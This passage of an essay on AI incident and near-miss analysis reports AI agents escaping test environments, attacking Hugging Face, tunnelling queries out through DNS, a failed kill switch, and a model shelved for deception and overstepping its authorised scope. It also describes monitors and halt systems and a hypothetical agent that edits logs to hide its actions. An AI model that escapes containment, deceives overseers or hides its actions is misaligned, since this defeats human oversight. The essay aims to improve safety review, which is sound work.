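The failed upload is a clear near miss, but neither law would require anyone to report it. Anthropic's four incidents would probably also have fallen outside SB 53, since the company reported no deaths or injuries and found no attempt to deceive its monitors. Whether they met the European definition would depend largely on how seriously the outside systems were damaged.

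One reason to keep legal reporting duties narrow is that a regulator told of every odd action by every agent would soon have more reports than it could read, as many hospitals already do. But if the law covers little besides serious harm, somebody else has to collect reports of near misses. Pilots have had a system for this since 1976, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Such a system could not rely on automated monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Staff and customers therefore need an easy way to report what they notice.

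The reports would also need more detail than AI incident databases usually contain. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that these databases rely largely on public information, which rarely includes an agent's written reasoning or a full record of its actions. They divide the causes of incidents into the way developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it worked, and its own errors in understanding or deciding. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools the agent used. The framework also applies to hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

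A near-miss system also needs a clear rule about what to report. *Hazardous states and accidents*, a forum post based on Leveson's ideas, gives an example from aviation. Safety boards investigate a flight that lands with less than 30 minutes of fuel, even if everybody on board is unharmed, whereas software companies often ignore near misses. An AI company could adopt a similar rule and report every task in which an agent could have destroyed the only copy of a customer's data, whether or not the agent tried.

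## How an AI organisation could study failures and successes together

Suppose the invented company adopts a reporting rule like aviation's, and after a few weeks its reviewers have 40 incidents to explain. In 32 of them the engineers were working under schedule pressure, so schedule pressure will probably go at the top of the report. Before writing that, the reviewers should find out how often engineers were under the same pressure when nothing went wrong.

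### Comparing incidents with uneventful tasks

The reviewers pick 400 uneventful tasks that match the incidents in type of work and in what the agent could access. They then look for two conditions in both groups.

| Condition | 40 incidents | 400 uneventful tasks | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | 32 (80 percent) | 312 (78 percent) | 1.1 |
| No second reviewer | 20 (50 percent) | 40 (10 percent) | 9 |

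The odds ratio is the odds of finding a condition among the incidents, divided by the odds of finding it among the uneventful tasks. A ratio of 1 means the condition is equally common in both groups. For the missing reviewer, the odds are 20 to 20 among the incidents and 40 to 360 among the uneventful tasks, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1/9, or 9. For schedule pressure, the odds are 32 to 8 and 312 to 88, so the ratio is about 1.1.

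An analyst who read only the incidents or only the uneventful tasks would give the company bad advice. They would blame schedule pressure first if they read only the incidents, because it was more common there than a missing second reviewer. If they read only the uneventful tasks, they would find 40 that went well without a second reviewer and might suggest dropping the second review to save time.

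The second mistake is easy to make because tasks without a second reviewer almost always go well. If the 40 incidents came from 40,000 tasks and the 400 uneventful ones were typical, about one in 200 tasks without a second reviewer ended in an incident, compared with one in 1,800 tasks with a second reviewer. Someone who watched 100 tasks that had no second reviewer would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no incident.

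One mistake, which Safety-II's supporters complain about, is to study only failures. *The normal work of creating reliability* (Hochstein, 2026) compares this to studying lottery winners to find out how to win. The winners may well have habits in common, but far more people with the same habits lost.

If the lack of a second reviewer contributed causally to the incidents, assigning one to every task would have prevented about 18 of the 40. Removing all schedule pressure would have prevented about four, though the data are also consistent with it preventing none.

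The calculation also shows how many tasks of each kind the company needs to study. A standard formula for the uncertainty in the logarithm of the odds ratio, which ignores the matching, adds up one term for each of the four counts:

√(1/20 + 1/20 + 1/40 + 1/360) ≈ 0.36

This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 18 for the missing reviewer and 0.5 to 2.5 for schedule pressure. Most of the uncertainty about the missing reviewer comes from the first two terms, which count incidents. With 160 uneventful tasks instead of 400, the interval would be 4 to 20, and with an unlimited number it would still be 4.8 to 17. Four uneventful tasks per incident therefore give nearly as precise an estimate as ten, and adding more cannot make up for having too few incidents. A company that replaced failure analysis with learning from success would lose the incident data, which is the scarcer half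 of the comparison.

### What could spoil the comparison

People look for explanations after an incident. An engineer whose agent deleted a customer's orders will remember that he had a deadline, while nobody asks about deadlines after a task that went well. Reviewers should therefore rely on records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as calendars and approval logs. Whoever reads the records should not know which tasks ended badly.

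Matching can also hide a cause, because a company can't learn anything about a condition that it has used for matching. For example, if the reviewers match each incident with uneventful tasks from the same week, and the whole company was under pressure that week, pressure will look equally common in both groups even if it is dangerous.

Incidents may not be independent either. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a single bug caused 15 of the 20 incidents without a second reviewer, all on one afternoon, the odds ratio of 9 could be a coincidence.

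Even a strong association may not be causal. Perhaps engineers skip the second review at night, when they are tired and more likely to make other mistakes. The company could test whether the review itself helps by choosing at random which tasks get a second reviewer, using only tasks where any harm would be easy to undo.

The hardest problem is that some tasks recorded as uneventful will contain failures that nobody has noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. Anyone who sampled apparently uneventful runs during that week could have included runs by the attacking agents.

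A missing second reviewer makes this worse, because that reviewer might have noticed the incident. If half of the incidents without a second reviewer go unnoticed, the true number is 40 instead of 20, and the true odds ratio is about 18, twice the company's estimate of 9.

### Failures that drop out of the record

Failures can also be missing from the record because whatever failed no longer exists. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, described this in 2003 as the undersampling of failure. A risky practice may make some companies very successful and ruin others. Managers learn mostly from companies that are still in business, so the practice looks better to them than it is.

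Suppose 100 start-ups let their agents release code without human approval, and another 100 require approval.

| | Do very well | Get by | Close down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Approval | 10 | 85 | 5 |

Half of the companies that dropped approval have closed. A consultant who visits only the surviving companies will find that 60 percent of those without approval are doing very well, compared with 11 percent of those with it, and she may well recommend dropping approval.

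The same thing can happen within one company. Engineers delete prompts that did not work, abandon training runs that went wrong and shelve models that failed their tests. If the company then studies how its best projects succeeded, it will examine only projects that survived. It should keep records of what it stopped, and why, for as long as it keeps records of what it released.

### Comparing before a catastrophe has happened

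A company that has never had a catastrophe cannot use this method to study catastrophes, because it has no cases and the first two terms of the formula would each be one divided by zero. It has to use precursors as its cases instead.

The company could start with the 30 or so tasks in ten million where two of the three protections against losing a hospital's records failed. If 10 percent of uneventful tasks had no second reviewer, compared with 25 percent of tasks with one failed protection and 50 percent of those with two, the company could reasonably expect the lack of a second reviewer to contribute to a catastrophe as well. That would still be an extrapolation, and a condition that is rare among the precursors could still be dangerous, as Anthropic found with its models' excuses.

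Some AI companies already have enough events for this kind of comparison. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. Most AI developers will have fewer, so they have good reason to pool their reports.

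### What there is to observe at OpenAI

So far the uneventful tasks have served mainly as a comparison group. Safety-II's supporters would also want to know how people keep such tasks uneventful. At an AI company, that means watching how staff sort through monitoring alerts, stop runs, repair faulty tests and catch problems before a release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires the model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. An organisation could look for failures and successes at each stage, and the last column of this table suggests what a reviewer could observe.

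| Stage | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Ordinary work to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Research in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | How staff decide whether an alert is real, and how they stop a run |
| Use by employees outside isolation | The model's own alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | What engineers do when a tool sends a risky action back to them for a decision |
| Public release | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards | How staff follow up warnings from the earlier stages |

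OpenAI's rules for alerts show why somebody should watch the work as well as read the rules. The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the pause, in August, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

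That is work-as-imagined. On 20 September, an agent in a search exercise that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop for another two and a half hours. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the "kill switch failed". If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

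The episode was therefore a success in detection but a failure in stopping. Reviewers would need to study what went well in the first 18 minutes, as well as the gap in the network controls and what happened over the next two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent layers. It also built a central system, Control Room, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system works on the servers that run the model, so it can stop the output even if a researcher has not written a stop function into her program. If Control Room breaks down, the output of the most advanced research models also stops.

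These look like good repairs, but Control Room shortens only the time between the order to stop and the halt. The public accounts do not show how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding to stop and how much was spent trying to stop. If most of it was spent deciding, a faster switch would not have helped much.

OpenAI could probably have found the slow halt without an escape. Its August improvements were a response to the Hugging Face attack, and Kahn concludes from the September escape that they were insufficient. If somebody had picked a few harmless jobs on an ordinary afternoon in early September, asked the people on duty to stop them, and timed how long it took, the test would probably have revealed a faulty stop mechanism and interrupted only a few jobs. Studying everyday work is a good way to find this kind of gap. It would have been much less likely to reveal the DNS route,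 a kind of flaw OpenAI now looks for by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The company could also use such observations to check its formal safety arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation might rely on the assumption that staff will stop a dangerous job within half an hour, which a reviewer can test at any time.

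False alarms are worth studying for a similar reason. Sidhu and colleagues point out that large numbers of alerts create a lot of work for the people who check them, and that balancing sensitivity against this workload may become harder as systems grow. If staff who see 50 false alarms a day have learned to close most of them in 20 seconds, which is another example of performance variability, the reviewer needs to know what they look at in that time and whether a real breach would look any different.

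OpenAI already examines a great deal of uneventful work, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. The monitors take a Safety-I approach, checking for violations even in runs that seem to have gone well. That is probably the right first check for the agents, but it leaves out what the staff did.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

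The clearest example of a successful catch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions.

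No customer had used the model, so a safety department that waits for harm would have nothing to investigate. A reviewer interested in success would ask who first thought that something was wrong, what she had seen, and how long it took for somebody with the authority to stop the release to listen to her. The reviewer would also ask whether anyone would have noticed the problem without one of the two evaluations.

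The case also needs failure analysis, because the training produced a model that was worse than its predecessor on both measures. A company that studied the episode only as a success might never find out why.

The model's customers do not exist, so nobody can use the result to confirm that the decision was right. This may be an advantage, because reviewers have to judge the decision on the evidence available when it was made.

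There are far too few models to calculate an odds ratio, but the reviewers could still compare cases by putting the same questions to people who worked on models that passed. If somebody had raised a similar concern about one of those models and managers had overruled it, comparing the two cases would teach the reviewers more than studying either alone.

Outside assessors may be better placed to ask how a problem was caught, because an employee may find it easier to tell someone from another organisation that it was mostly luck. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within the company. The protocols also cover discussions with employees.

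### Why software companies rarely study ordinary work

Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, is sympathetic to Safety-II, but he knows of no reliability team at any technology company that studies what people do when nothing seems to be happening. He adds that if such teams exist, they are not writing about it. Even engineers who follow resilience engineering mostly try to improve how companies examine incidents. The closest thing to a study of normal work may be the shadowing that new employees do.

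OpenAI's accounts do not fill this gap. They describe rules, incidents and repairs, and give more detail about an incident on one afternoon in September than about how staff handle alerts in an ordinary week.

Hochstein gives several reasons. People tend to assume that a system stays up unless somebody does something wrong, so they do not think of normal work as producing reliability. Incidents also attract more attention because they are troubling. When every indicator is green, managers feel free to think about something else.

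Software work is also hard to observe because engineers mostly work alone at a computer. Hollnagel recommends interviews and field observation, but an observer who follows discussions on Slack or Zoom will still miss much of what matters. Hochstein thinks interviews are the most promising method, though he admits that the industry has no experience of using what it learns from them to improve reliability. Few companies publish examples that others could copy.

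A reader commenting on Hochstein's post adds that successful work often leaves no trace. An engineer might notice a problem in the afternoon and fix it before it wakes anyone at night, and nobody writes it down. Incident reports usually have a section on what went well, but the reader says nobody fills it in seriously. He suggests more specific questions, such as what work stopped the incident from being worse, and what the engineer on duty already knew that let her close it in eight minutes.

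AI companies have an advantage here because their agents can leave detailed logs of what they did. Engineers who work through agents also leave a record of what they asked for, what they rejected and how long they spent on each output. A reviewer could learn from this record that engineers make backups before handing a database job to an agent, but she would still have to ask them why. She would also have to convince them that nobody will use the logs to punish people for shortcuts, or they will take shortcuts where she can't see them.

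### Dividing the reviewers' hours

The invented company still has only 100 hours for each day's tasks. It should divide those hours according to how severe and reversible the actual and possible outcomes are, because frequency is a poor guide to expected harm.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly recommends automating the agents' low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. It is a perspective article without new data, but the same grading works for reviews. Here is one way to divide the 100 hours.

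| What the reviewers study | Harm so far | What could have been irreversible | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deleted database | An hour of orders | Loss of all the orders, if the backup had failed | 35 |
| The edited log | None | Serious damage that nobody could trace | 20 |
| The failed password upload | None | Theft of customers' data before anyone changed the passwords | 15 |
| 20 quiet tasks | None known | Depends on the agent's access | 30 |

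The hours are a matter of judgement. The edited log gets more time than the failed upload because a company can change its passwords, while an agent that hides its actions undermines every other review. If the company had already seen 50 failed uploads with the same cause, it could only count the next one and spend the 15 hours elsewhere.

Twelve of the 20 quiet tasks would be matched comparisons, four for each halted task. The other eight would come from tasks in which the agent could have destroyed something irreplaceable. Suppose 50 of the 997 tasks fit that description and one of the 50 contains a dangerous flaw. Drawing eight of the 50 gives a 16 percent chance of including it, compared with less than 1 percent if the reviewers draw eight from all 997. Reviewers who later treated the sample as typical would overestimate how often agents have dangerous access.

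A company should apply any such division flexibly. After a new kind of failure that could have been irreversible, the reviewers should stop reviewing uneventful tasks until they understand it. In a calm month they can spend more time on ordinary work, timed halts and hazard analysis. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's policy is to investigate any breakdown in its safeguards, whether or not it did harm, which seems a sensible minimum.

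### When success reviews become self-praise

Reviews of success appeal to people largely because they are pleasant, but this is also their main danger. Learning from Excellence, for instance, begins with praise, and a busy company could easily stop there. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a related problem among users of AI, which they call calibration debt. Repeated satisfactory use can lead people to rely on a system more than the evidence warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct them. A safety team that hears every month how well its safeguards worked could likewise come to trust them too much.

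Several signs should worry a manager:

- The reviews never find a mistake, though every long piece of work contains some.
- The people who did the work also choose which successes to review.
- Every success is a dramatic rescue, and nobody asks why the company needed so many rescues.
- The reports describe the result in detail but say little about how people achieved it or what nearly went wrong.
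- Managers quote the reviews when they want to relax a safeguard or bring a release forward.

The last is probably the most serious, because it turns a safety exercise into an argument for taking more risk. Boeing used the tanker's good record as such an argument.

A company can test how well its reviewers find problems in successful tasks. It could slip ten tasks with planted flaws into the next batch of successes and count how many the reviewers report. If they find two, they are not examining the work closely enough for the reviews to be worth the time. The company could also give the same tasks to a second group without revealing the outcomes. If the second group finds many more problems, the first group has been judging the work by its results.

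The reviewers should also have to name something that would have changed their minds. A reviewer who calls the handling of an alert excellent because the engineer stopped the job within ten minutes has set a standard that the next engineer might fail to meet. If she calls it excellent because the team showed great commitment, no future event could prove her wrong, and nobody can learn from her judgment what to do when the next alert arrives.
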